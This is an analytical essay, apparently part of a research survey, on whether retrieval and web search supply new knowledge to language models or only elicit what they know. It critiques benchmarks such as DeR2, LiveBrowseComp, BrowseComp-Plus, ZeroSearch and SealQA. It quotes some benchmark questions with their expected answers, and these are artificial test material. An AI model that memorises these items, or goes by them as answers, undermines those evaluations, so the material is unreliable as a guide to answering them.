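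A worked solution can elicit reasoning, but like a document, it also supplies knowledge if it shows a method the model never learned.

The best argument for elicitation is that the traces came from an older model. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B are better at math than Gemini-2-thinking, so they can probably already use most of the methods in its traces. The traces could still supply some knowledge, because 59,000 solved problems may include useful tricks that even a stronger model hasn't learned. Scores also depended heavily on which model wrote the traces. For the same 59,000 problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 80.0% on AIME with chunks from Gemini-2-thinking, 68.3% with chunks from QwQ-32B and 45.0% with chunks from GPT-OSS-120B. Solutions to the same problems should share many methods, so the way a trace presents a method must matter too.

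One experiment bears more directly on whether retrieval supplies knowledge. Wu and colleagues tried Reasoning Memory on a Llama model that Nvidia had probably trained on versions of the same collection of traces. Compared with selecting short answers without retrieval, the procedures raised its AIME 2024 score from 69.2% to 70.8%, or half a problem on average. They lowered its GPQA Diamond score from 54.8% to 53.4% and made no difference on programming problems. A model that has already learned from the traces seems to gain almost nothing from retrieving them, which suggests that the procedures had given other models something new.

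The experiment with codebooks gave the opposite result, perhaps because that model had only learned to recite the entries it needed, whereas training on traces also lets a model practice applying methods. Wu and colleagues also caution that they don't know exactly what Nvidia's model trained on, and that their library covers only about a tenth of the original collection. The other Llama version of the same size had gained only 2 or 3 points from procedures, so it had little gain to lose.

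A better test would begin with the problems that a model solves only with retrieval. Researchers could sample many unaided answers to each, with enough tokens to finish, and check whether the model ever uses the method from the retrieved solution. They could also ask it to describe the method without showing it the problem. If it can do either, the retrieved solution reminded the model of a method it already knew. A few failures would prove little. Gemini failed the problem about cousins eight times in a row without retrieval, but it never reached an answer.

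## Scientific problems with the evidence supplied in four ways

When retrieval fails to help a model with a hard problem, the search engine may have missed the right text, or the model may have been unable to use it. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, DeR2, that separates these possibilities. It gives models the same scientific problems with four different sets of supporting material, all fixed in advance, so search quality cannot affect the results. ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of the company behind TikTok, built DeR2 with M-A-P, a nonprofit research community.

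### From a paper to a problem

Each problem comes from a theoretical paper published between 2023 and 2025, in fields that include physics, mathematics and information technology. The 81 writers were PhD students at leading Chinese universities. They wrote problems only in their own fields and received 2,500 yuan per problem. From each paper, the writer prepared a question, an answer that is easy to check, a list of the concepts needed (including theorems and formulas), and the reasoning that leads from these concepts to the answer.

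The writer then tested the question on a model without internet access, such as DeepSeek-R1-0528. The model had to fail all three attempts when given only the question. When also given the concepts, it had to succeed at least once and fail at least once in three attempts. A reviewer later repeated these tests.

Finally, the writer collected documents, starting from the paper's reference list. Each concept needed at least one document that explained it. Other documents were distractors, which covered the same topic but contained none of the concepts. No document could reveal the answer. Each problem has 6.5 documents on average.

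### What each kind of material added

Ying and colleagues ran 14 models twice in each condition. The table gives the average scores for all 14 and the scores of three of them.

| Material supplied | Average of 14 models | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 55.9 | 65.8 | 64.2 | 60.5 |
| Question and needed concepts | 75.4 | 83.8 | 80.9 | 78.3 |
| Question and relevant documents | 62.9 | 71.4 | 68.3 | 64.8 |
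| Question, relevant documents and distractors | 51.2 | 71.1 | 53.7 | 66.0 |

Giving models the concepts raised their average score from 55.9 to 75.4, a gain of 19.5 points. When models had to extract the concepts from relevant documents, the average fell by 12.5 points to 62.9. Adding distractors lowered it by another 11.7 points to 51.2, so models with the full set of documents scored 4.7 points lower on average than models with no documents.

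Relevant documents alone raised all 14 models' scores by 2.7 to 12.6 points. With distractors added, 12 of the 14 scored lower than they had with the question alone.

Without distractors, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored within about three points of each other. Adding distractors lowered GPT-5.2's score by only 0.3 points, so the full set of documents still raised it from 65.8 for the question alone to 71.1. The distractors lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 14.6 points, to 53.7, compared with 64.2 for the question alone. General ability doesn't explain the difference, because Gemini 3 Flash, a lighter model from the same family, scored slightly higher with distractors than without them.

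### Concepts named but not used

Models lost about a quarter of the available points even when they were given the concepts. Ying and colleagues attribute many of these losses to models that name a concept correctly but don't carry out the procedure it describes.

One example comes from Schubert calculus, which counts the geometric objects that meet a set of conditions. The problem asks how many equations a method called the "lifted formulation" needs for three particular permutations of the numbers 1 to 4. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a list of concepts that described this method, along with a theorem for turning the geometric conditions into equations. It named the method but used an invented rule, counting the places where a number comes just before a smaller one. There are two such places in 2143 and one in each of the other permutations, so it answered 4 instead of the correct 7.

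The list mentions these places only because the last of them determines how many columns of a matrix to use. The list describes the theorem in general terms and never states how many equations each condition produces. A model that hadn't already learned the method would have had to work out a lot, so the error doesn't necessarily show that the model failed to follow a clear procedure.

To find out how common such errors are, the researchers planned to sample 50 wrong answers per condition from each of five models. They had Doubao-Seed-1.6, a ByteDance model, give each answer one or two labels: a missing concept, a misused concept, faulty reasoning, or an error in calculation or notation. They conclude that supplying the concepts largely eliminates conceptual errors and leaves mostly procedural ones.

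The counts don't support this conclusion. When the concepts were supplied, labels for missing concepts fell from about 39 per model to 9, but labels for faulty reasoning also fell, from 39 to 8. There were only about 22 labels per model in total, too few for 50 wrong answers, so the samples in this condition were probably much smaller. Missing concepts fell only from 47% to 42% of all labels. Misused concepts rose from 3% to about 17%, which fits the researchers' explanation but is only about four labels per model.

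Doubao-Seed-1.6 also checked what share of the needed concepts appeared in each model's reasoning. The share was 69% when the models had the list and 28% in each of the other conditions. Relevant documents raised the five models' average score from 55.2 to 61.7 but did not measurably increase their use of the needed concepts. The documents may have suggested other routes to the answer, or Doubao-Seed-1.6 may have missed concepts expressed in different words.

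### What the list of concepts gives away

Ying and colleagues call the 19.5-point gap between the question alone and the question with concepts "knowledge loss", but the concept lists supply more than knowledge.

The task in one problem is to find how quickly an algorithm can learn a layer of attention heads from random examples. The six concepts on the list are essentially the algorithm's steps in order: make a rough estimate of some of the layer's weights, use it to narrow down the rest, improve the estimate, narrow them down again, list the remaining candidates and try every combination. The last item also explains where one factor in the answer comes from. Without the list, Claude Opus 4.1 relied on general learning theory and gave a running time whose exponent was proportional to the number of heads, but the correct exponent grows with the cube of that number. The list would have given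 it a plan for the solution as well as the missing facts. GPT-5.2's hints for mathematics problems had a similar advantage, because a stronger model had already selected what was relevant.

In another problem, the list supplies part of the question. It asks for a black hole solution in "bumblebee" gravity, a variant of general relativity with an extra field, when there is also "an external coupled matter field". Gemini 3 Pro, which had the full set of documents, gave the solution for empty space:

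$$A(r) = 1 - \frac{2M}{r}$$

where M is the mass of the black hole and r the distance from its center. The expected answer has a further term that depends on electric charge. Gemini was wrong to ignore the matter field, but the question never states that this field is electromagnetic. Only the list of concepts does.

The scoring also favored models that had the list. Doubao-Seed-1.6 graded each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The grading prompt included the list of concepts, and an answer got a full score only if its reasoning used all the necessary ones. A model that had seen the list would naturally use them, while a model that reached the right answer another way could lose points. Doubao-Seed-1.6 was also one of the 14 models tested, but it scored below average in every condition, so there is no sign that it favored its own answers.

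The screening made the gap wider still, because it selected problems for which concepts help. Suppose that the screening model has a probability q of solving a problem from the question alone and r of solving it with the concepts. The problem passes one round of screening with probability

$$(1-q)^3 \left[\,1 - r^3 - (1-r)^3\,\right]$$

The first factor is the chance of three failures without the concepts, and the second is the chance of a mixed result with them. If the chance of solving a problem is 0.5 with or without the concepts, the problem passes about 9% of the time. If the concepts raise that chance from 0.1 to 0.5, it passes about 55% of the time. The benchmark is about six times as likely to keep a problem where the concepts help this much as one where they make no difference, and the reviewer's repeat of the tests increases that ratio. The 19.5 points can't be taken as an estimate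 of how much concepts help with scientific problems in general.

### Half the score without any evidence

The screening was supposed to leave only problems that a model can't solve from what it already knows. Yet the 14 models averaged 55.9 with the question alone, and none scored below 49.

Most of the models were newer than DeepSeek-R1-0528 and some were much stronger, which probably explains part of this. Luck probably explains little, since a problem that the screening model solves 30% of the time has only a 12% chance of going unsolved in six attempts. Partial credit may explain more. Answers with serious errors could still earn a quarter or half of the points, so an average of 55.9 doesn't mean that the models solved 55.9% of the problems.

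The models evidently had much of the necessary knowledge already. The supporting documents come from the reference lists of papers published in 2023–2025, so many are old enough to have been in the models' training data. Supplying a concept could therefore have reminded a model of something it had learned, or shown it which part of its knowledge to use. The researchers didn't check whether the models could already explain the concepts, so the 19.5 points could come from supply, elicitation or a mixture of the two.

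The high unaided scores also make the losses harder to interpret. Retrieval can spoil answers that a model would otherwise have got right, and DeR2's averages combine problems that models could solve alone with problems they couldn't. Reporting the two kinds separately would show whether distractors mostly prevent models from using the documents or mostly disrupt solutions that the models could have found alone.

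### Why distractors cost so much

Ying and colleagues favor the idea that distractors disrupt solutions. They suggest that a model given documents often abandons a workable approach of its own and then fails to build a new one from the documents. Since relevant documents alone helped every model, the distractors, rather than the mere presence of documents, would have to trigger this.

The instructions may also have contributed. In both conditions with documents, the models had to list the files and open them one at a time with a tool. The researchers told them not to guess and to answer only when they could justify the answer from what they had read, but gave no such warning with the question alone. A model may therefore have withheld an answer that it could work out but could not support from the files. In the experiments on knowledge conflicts, telling models which source to trust could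 reverse most of their answers.

These instructions make the 4.7-point fall from the question alone to the full set hard to interpret. They can't fully explain the 11.7 points lost to distractors, because the models had the same instructions with and without distractors, but the instructions and distractors could interact. A model that opens several distractors first may stop before it reaches the file it needs, or may conclude that the files don't support its answer. Telling models they could also use their own knowledge would show how much of the loss comes from caution.

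The researchers also cut the middle out of any text longer than 30,000 characters, keeping the first and last 15,000. That leaves about 5,000 words, fewer than many theoretical papers contain. The middle of a paper often has the main derivations, while the end may be mostly references. The problem writers had checked that the documents contained the needed concepts, but the cut could have removed them. Some of the 12.5 points attributed to poor extraction may therefore reflect evidence that the models never saw. In the bumblebee problem, Gemini 3 Pro noted that a derivation "was truncated in the retrieved text" and worked backwards from an equation later in the paper. This example shows that models did encounter such gaps, although the cut probably didn't cause the error here, because the paper dealt with empty space anyway.

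How much the cut affects the distractor result depends on whether the researchers applied it to each file or to all the files together. They replaced the missing text with a note that an "observation" had been truncated. "Observation" usually refers to a tool's output, so they probably cut each file separately, in which case adding distractors would not have removed any more evidence. If they cut the combined text, each distractor could have pushed out relevant material.

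Later scores give another reason for caution about Gemini 3 Pro's fall. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports DeR2 scores of 66.1 for Gemini 3 Pro and 58.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the original study, they scored 53.7 and 45.2 with the full set of documents. The card describes the documents as "noisy", which suggests that the new scores also come from the full set. If so, a change in the setup eliminated most of the harm from distractors. But the new scores are also close to the original ones for relevant documents alone (68.3 and 59.1), so they may come from that condition instead.

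### One passage at a time

A simpler experiment distinguishes the harm caused by losing evidence from the harm caused by a distractor. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) gave models five passages for each question from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from Wikipedia. They then removed one passage, usually one the model had relied on, or replaced it with a passage that didn't support the answer.

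| Passages supplied | Qwen-3 8B (% correct) | GPT-5.2 (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 58.5 | 69 |
| Key passage removed | 28.5 | 48 |
| Key passage replaced by a distractor | 27.0 | 49 |
| Key passage included twice | 58.5 | 67 |

Replacing the passage was hardly worse than removing it, so nearly all the harm came from losing the evidence. This fits GPT-5.2's resistance to distractors in DeR2. Other models' large losses there don't contradict it, because DeR2 keeps the relevant documents and adds distractors to them, and its documents are much longer. Jain and Vedam also used only 200 questions for Qwen and 100 for GPT-5.2, too few to detect a small effect.

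They found that one passage can make up for the loss of another. For 7 of 51 questions, removing either of two supporting passages left the answer unchanged, but removing both led to a wrong one. Shortening the documents in DeR2 could have had a similar effect. A model might still answer correctly without one paper's explanation of a concept if another paper also explains it, but not if shortening removes both explanations.

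Supplied text also lowered a score on a benchmark other than DeR2. *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces HybridRAG-Bench, which has about 2,900 questions that a language model wrote from recent papers on reinforcement learning, public policy and bioinformatics. Retrieving passages from the papers usually raised accuracy, often by more than 10 points. The exception was DeepSeek V3.2 on the policy questions, where accuracy fell from 43.6% to 41.8%.

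The averages combine much larger gains and losses on different types of question. On policy questions that asked for a fact under some condition, such as a particular year, Qwen2.5-72B got 27% right by reasoning step by step without retrieval and 68% right with retrieved passages. On counterfactual questions, which ask how a result would change if some detail were different, its accuracy fell from 92% to 23% with retrieval. Its accuracy on counterfactual questions also fell in the other two fields, from 83–87% to 41–49%.

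Lin and colleagues designed the benchmark to require retrieval, but Qwen evidently didn't need it for the counterfactual questions. Qwen did even worse on them, at 0–8%, when the researchers supplied only isolated facts about the things each question mentioned. They found that it often replied "I don't know" because the facts didn't settle what would happen in the hypothetical case. The supplied facts led Qwen to decline to answer questions it could usually answer by reasoning. DeR2 explicitly told models not to guess, and some of the losses it reports may have the same cause.

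## Search agents with and without the evidence they need

The models in DeR2 received a fixed set of documents, but a search agent has to find its own, and it can use what it already knows to decide what to look for. It may even think of the right answer first and then look for a page that confirms it. An evaluation that checks only final answers can't distinguish this agent from one that learned the answer from the page.

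*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the social media company Xiaohongshu, tries to distinguish between these agents. It starts from BrowseComp, a 2025 benchmark of 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find but easy to check. The questions describe things indirectly; for example, one asks for the name of a school and gives clues such as a three-day event it held in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003.

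### Answering from memory

The researchers first tested six models without any tools on BrowseComp and three other benchmarks. MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% on BrowseComp, and Kimi K2.6 scored 62.0% on a Chinese counterpart. The average over all 24 combinations of model and benchmark was 38.9%.

These are pass@4 scores, which count a question as solved if at least one of four attempts is right. If MiniMax got each of its solved questions right only once, its average accuracy would be about 11%. The study's main results with search are averages over four attempts, so comparing MiniMax's 44.5% without search to its main BrowseComp score of 60.4% understates how much search helped. Tools added 28.5 points when both conditions were scored by pass@4.

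Tools raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 49.4 points, from 20.4%. However, the researchers had turned off its thinking in the closed-book test. Thinking helps models recall stored facts, so some of this gain may come from thinking rather than search.

### Taking the evidence away

The second test needed a collection of documents from which the researchers could remove the evidence, and Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) had built one in *BrowseComp-Plus*. They gave OpenAI's o3 each BrowseComp question with its answer and had it find web pages supporting every clue. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the pages and looking for missing ones, which left 830 questions with complete evidence. Each question has an average of 6.1 evidence documents, including 2.9 that contain the answer. To make the search difficult, Chen and colleagues added pages that Google returned for parts of each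 question. The collection has 100,195 documents.

When the evidence was available to search, accuracy depended heavily on how well the search engine worked. GPT-4.1 answered 14.6% of the questions correctly with a search engine that matches words and 35.4% with one that compares vectors. When Chen and colleagues gave it all the evidence documents instead of having it search, it answered 93.5% correctly. Qwen3-32B rose from 10.4% with the vector-based search engine to 83.3% with the evidence supplied. Both models could usually answer correctly from the evidence, so their low scores with search came mainly from failing to find it.

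*LiveBrowseComp* did the opposite and removed every evidence document from the collection. In this *evidence-blocked search*, an agent can search as usual but finds only pages that are irrelevant or merely look relevant. The table gives the pass@4 scores.

| Model | Closed-book (%) | Evidence-blocked search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
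| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

All six models did much worse with a useless search engine than with none. The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses, and that when a search fails to confirm a guess, it leads them away from correct answers.

### Failing or declining to answer

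Differences in the prompts may also explain the 20-point fall. The closed-book prompt told models to commit to an answer and, when uncertain, to "make your best educated guess". The standard prompt for search agents told them to research rigorously using several sources and "avoid unsupported speculation". An agent that declined to answer because it found no support was following its instructions, but was graded as wrong. The study doesn't report how often agents declined, so it's unclear how much of the fall came from declining and how much from choosing a wrong answer.

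DeR2's instructions not to guess may have lowered scores in the same way. Pass@4 adds to the effect, because a model that declines every time gives up the chance to make four different guesses, only one of which has to be right.

An agent also has good reason to lose confidence when its search finds nothing. Suppose it thinks its guess is 40% likely to be right, and that a search would find support for a right answer 80% of the time and never for a wrong one. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that the guess is right is

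$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.2}{0.4 \times 0.2 + 0.6} = \frac{0.08}{0.68} \approx 0.12$$

The agents did not know that the evidence had been removed, so this loss of confidence would be reasonable. But an answer with a 12% chance of being right may still be the best available. An agent would be most useful if it gave its guess and explained that no page confirmed it, and the grading would have counted that reply as correct if the guess was right. The low scores therefore show that agents rarely gave the answers they could have given without searching, whatever their reason.

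Running the closed-book test with the search prompt would separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the documents. Telling the search agents to guess when they found nothing would also help.

The test is also relevant to whether search elicits knowledge, because the remaining documents were often on related subjects and could have reminded a model of the answer, as lists of related facts did for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The scores show no sign of this, but a model that remembered an answer and withheld it because it lacked support would also have scored zero.

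### Where the queries came from

In the third test, the researchers traced the key information in each query to where it first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries used information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result. This share rose as the search went on, to 70–80% according to the description of the study's chart in The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*.

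This is weaker evidence of confirmation than it seems. BrowseComp questions leave out the names a searcher needs, so anyone answering them has to think of candidates and check them. A model can also work out a new search term from what it has read. If one page gives the year a school opened and another states that it closed twelve years later, the closing year may first appear in the model's reasoning even though the model calculated it from the search results.

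The researchers also counted how often agents used the evidence they found. After retrieving a document that supported the answer, the four models tested mentioned its evidence within the next three rounds only 24.7–32.2% of the time. Some of these omissions must be real failures. Others may be harmless, because a question has about six evidence documents and an agent doesn't need to discuss a second page about a clue it has already settled. Agents evidently use enough of what they find to improve their answers, since GPT-5's accuracy in Chen and colleagues' experiments rose from 55.9% to 70.1% with a better search engine.

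### Questions about the last 90 days

A model can't confirm a guess from memory if it has never seen the facts. The researchers therefore wrote 335 new questions, each depending on at least one fact published in the 90 days before they built the benchmark. They took the facts from sources such as film and game databases, earthquake records and lists of software vulnerabilities, and left out widely reported events. They discarded a question if any of three people could solve it within 30 minutes, or if older pages could replace all the recent ones.

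One question describes a vulnerability disclosed in 2026 and asks for the year of an older one of the same type in an email marketing tool. It identifies the older vulnerability partly by comparing the two severity scores. The answer is 2020. A model may have learned about the older vulnerability in training, but it needs the recent facts to know which one the question means. Search can therefore supply the recent facts while the model recalls the rest.

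Without tools, every model scored below 2% on the new benchmark, LiveBrowseComp. With search, the models scored much lower on it than on BrowseComp. The table gives averages over four attempts.

| Model | BrowseComp (%) | LiveBrowseComp (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
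| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |

The models answered less than 2% of the questions correctly without tools and 28.0–43.2% with them. This is strong evidence that search supplies knowledge, because nearly all of the correct answers required something the models didn't have. The result also counts against the idea that agents can only confirm what they already believe, because they had almost no chance of guessing these answers.

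*LiveBrowseComp* describes the drops from BrowseComp as roughly 25–40 points, but its own scores give a range of 13.8 to 35.8. It also argues that rankings on the old benchmark no longer reliably predict performance on the new one. It reports a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. This is still a substantial correlation, and the published scores give a slightly higher one. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the rank correlation is

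$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 50}{11 \times 120} \approx 0.77$$

DeepSeek v3.2 rose from eleventh place to sixth, which accounts for 25 of the 50 in the sum of squared rank differences. The correlation among the other ten models is 0.92. The old benchmark therefore predicts the new ranking well, except for DeepSeek v3.2.

### Why the scores fell

The researchers attribute the drop to the loss of memory, not to harder questions. To compare difficulty, they had people who hadn't written any of the questions try both benchmarks using only web search. These people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, and spent about the same time on each.

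Questions that are equally hard for people can differ in difficulty for agents. The agents used one search provider, which returned up to ten results per query, and a tool that summarized each page they opened. New pages about obscure subjects may be missing from that provider's index or hard for the tool to read, while a person can open the original database and browse it. The researchers acknowledge that the results might differ with another provider.

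If lost memory caused most of the drop, the models with the highest closed-book scores should have dropped the most. The published scores barely show this pattern. MiniMax M2.5 had more than twice the closed-book score of Kimi K2.5 (44.5% compared with 19.7%), but its drop was only 2.3 points larger. Six models are too few to rule out a relationship, and a high closed-book score may partly reflect how often a model guesses. Still, memory may account for less of the drop than the study claims.

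The number of steps better supports the researchers' explanation. On BrowseComp, agents finished many questions after only a few searches, which fits a quick check of an answer they already had in mind. These short runs largely disappeared on the new benchmark.

The benchmark will also lose its main advantage as newer models train on more recent data. Claude Opus 5, a later model from Anthropic, has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. One of the study's examples is a film released in March 2026, so a model with that cutoff might have learned about it in training. The closed-book scores below 2% apply only to the models tested and would need to be measured again for newer ones.

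### Leaked questions or learned facts

A model could also do well on BrowseComp without search because the questions and answers were in its training data. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) warns that papers, leaderboards and logs increasingly expose both. *LiveBrowseComp* argues that leakage is not the whole explanation, since a model with broad knowledge can solve questions it has never seen. That is plausible, but the paper's experiments don't test it. Its new benchmark uses recent facts, which removes both leaked answers and ordinary knowledge, so the low closed-book scores fit either explanation.

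MiniMax M2.5's result is the most suspicious. The model has 230 billion weights, but without tools it scored about twice as high as models three to seven times its size, even though larger models usually store more facts. It may have trained on leaked questions or similar ones, or it may guess more readily.

Older models provide some evidence that models can solve BrowseComp questions without leakage. *SSRL* (Fan, Zhang et al., 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B without search. Both were released before BrowseComp, so they can't have seen it. Given enough attempts per question, both solved more of the questions than OpenAI's o1, which had scored 10%. They must have combined facts they knew or guessed well, but with so many attempts, lucky guesses could make up a large share of the successes.

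A better test would use newly written questions about old facts. A model that did as well on these as on BrowseComp would be relying on general knowledge, while a much lower score would point to leakage. Researchers could also run evidence-blocked search on newer collections. *CORE* (2026) describes one with 232 questions and six million Wikipedia articles, and another that keeps only the BrowseComp-Plus questions for which a separately built web collection supports every step.

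### A language model in place of the search engine

Another way to study what search contributes is to keep the search process but replace the search engine with a language model. Two similar-sounding studies from 2025 did this, but they answer different questions.

Fan and colleagues had the model think, write a query, write the "search results" itself from memory, and continue until it could answer. The model received no outside text during this process, so any improvement comes from better use of what is in the weights. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and, to a much smaller extent, the required format.

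After this training, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 43.1% on six question sets, up from 25.0% when it reasoned step by step. The same model got much of that gain from training to reason without writing queries or results, reaching 38.6%. Imitating search added the other 4.5 points, and it added 8.7 points for a smaller Llama model. The grading required answers to match the expected wording exactly, so part of the gain may come from better phrasing, as in Ma and Hewitt's experiments.

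Fan and colleagues then replaced the invented results with real ones, using the same trained models. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | Step-by-step reasoning (%) | Trained, writing its own results (%) | Trained, up to three real searches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.7 | 35.2 | 41.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.0 | 43.1 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.7 | 26.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4 | 30.2 | 47.9 |

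Qwen2.5-7B gained 17.7 points from real search results, so text generated from its own memory was a poor substitute. The real pages probably supplied some facts it had never learned and others it had failed to recall.

After Llama 3.1 8B was trained to write its own search results, giving it up to three real searches lowered its score by 7.6 points. The model could use retrieved text before that training, when adding passages from Google raised its score from 25.0% to 39.2%. Fan and colleagues suggest that real results differ too much from the ones it had learned to write. If so, adding search can lower a model's score because the results don't match its training, even when the pages contain useful facts.

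In another experiment, Fan and colleagues trained small models on test questions without the correct answers, rewarding whichever answer the model gave most often. Llama 3.2 3B then scored 6.2% on BrowseComp without search and 4.1% with it. In the individual cases they examined, these models tended to name a candidate first and then check it against the clues. *LiveBrowseComp* attributes the same behavior to much larger agents.

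*ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the search engine during training with a second language model that wrote the documents. This model's prompt contained the correct answer to each question, so its documents could include facts that neither model knew. All the tests used real Google results, so the study shows whether a model can learn to search without a real search engine, but not whether it can answer questions without one.

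The second model wrote useful or misleading documents on request, and Sun and colleagues made misleading ones more common as training went on. Once a share t of the training was complete, the probability of a misleading document was

$$P(t) = q_0 + (q_1 - q_0)\,\frac{4^{t} - 1}{3}$$

where q₀ is the probability at the start of training and q₁ the probability at the end. If the probability rises from 0 to 60%, for example, it is only 20% halfway through, because the fraction is then (2 − 1)/3. The model can learn to search with mostly good results before it has to cope with bad ones. For Qwen2.5-3B, this schedule gave an average score of 34.5%, compared with 32.6% when half the documents were misleading throughout.

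Qwen2.5-3B did slightly better when trained with documents written by a 14-billion-parameter model in place of search results than when trained with Google, which gave a score of 32.8%. A model can therefore learn to write queries and read pages without real search results.

Retrieved documents matter much more when the model has to answer. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 27.2% when trained to reason without search and 40.9% when trained with ZeroSearch and tested with Google. Search helped far more on PopQA, which asks for single facts, often about obscure subjects, than on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which requires combining facts from Wikipedia. Accuracy on PopQA was 27.4% without search and 60.4% with it, compared with 29.2% and 34.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

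### Scores with and without tools

Developers often report a new model's scores both with and without tools. One of the most common benchmarks for this is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from many subjects. The difference between the two scores shows how much the tools add only if the model and the other test conditions are the same.

Scores for the same model can also vary between tests. Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 59.0% without tools in Anthropic's own results. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that it scored 53% in an independent test and refused to answer 9% of the questions. If the testers counted refusals as wrong, it got about 58% of the remaining questions right, close to Anthropic's figure. Refusals could then explain most of the gap. Declining to answer may similarly explain part of the fall in the evidence-blocked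 test.

Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, scored 56.8% on *Humanity's Last Exam* without tools and 64.7% with them, according to a web page on the benchmark. The testers blocked sites known to discuss the questions and had another model check the transcripts for answers copied from such sites, so the 7.9-point difference is unlikely to come mainly from finding the test's answers online.

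Even these 7.9 points don't measure the effect of search alone. The tools also let the model run code, which can solve a calculation without supplying any facts. The software condensed the model's earlier work every 50,000 tokens so that it could continue for up to 3 million, and the extra time to think could raise the score even if the model never opened a web page. Separating these effects would take a third test in which the model could run code and work for just as long but had no web access.

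## Search results that disagree or lack the answer

In evidence-blocked search, researchers remove the evidence on purpose. An ordinary web search can fail in similar ways, by returning pages that contradict each other or that cover the right subject but don't give the answer.

Joren and colleagues labeled retrieved text without looking at the model's answer, to separate errors caused by inadequate text from errors in using the text. Text is *sufficient context* if it allows a plausible, definite answer, even if the reader has to combine several statements. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory text is insufficient. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. A clear but false passage also counts as sufficient, because the label doesn't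 depend on the correct answer.

The strongest models tested, from 2024, did well when the text was sufficient to answer the question. When they failed, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Better search would not prevent these errors. Insufficient text was also common. In Musique, a set of multi-step questions that comes with its own passages, the passages were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions.

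### Questions chosen to defeat search

*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) is a benchmark of questions that look natural but lead search engines to conflicting or unhelpful pages. One question asks which two countries share the longest continuous border. The expected answer is Kazakhstan and Russia, but GPT-5 answered Canada and the United States without searching, treating the answer as a stable fact that didn't need a search. The border between Canada and the United States is longer in total, but it includes a separate stretch along Alaska.

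The benchmark has three sets:

- Seal-0 has 111 questions that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their smaller versions and Llama 4 Scout all failed in 10–15 attempts, with and without search.
- Seal-Hard has 254 questions, made up of Seal-0 and other difficult questions that some of these models occasionally got right.
- LongSeal pairs each Seal-Hard question with one helpful document hidden among many distractors.

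The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The GPT models used ChatGPT's own search, while the researchers pasted Google results into the prompts of the other two.

| Model | Seal-0, no search | Seal-0, search | Seal-Hard, no search | Seal-Hard, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.3 | 41.4 | 16.9 | 60.2 |
| GPT-5 | 15.3 | 43.2 | 37.8 | 63.8 |
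| Qwen3-235B | 0.0 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 22.4 | 11.0 |

GPT-4.1 scored zero on Seal-0 because Pham and colleagues kept only questions it failed. GPT-5's gain from search may be inflated, since they tested it after publishing the questions and could not stop it from finding them online.

Search halved DeepSeek-R1's score on Seal-Hard, mostly on questions about older facts. Of the 149 questions whose answers had not changed since before 2024, the model got 53 right without search and 22 with it. Of the 56 questions about 2025, it got none right without search and three with it. The search results supplied a few recent facts but kept the model from giving many answers it could produce without them. A later version of the model lost only about 4 points overall when it used search.

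Pham and colleagues also labeled each question by whether its search results conflicted or lacked the right answer. They report that results without the right answer do more damage, but GPT-5 gained about 26 points from search on both kinds of question. The labels describe the results of searching for the question itself, so GPT-5 may have found better pages by writing different queries.

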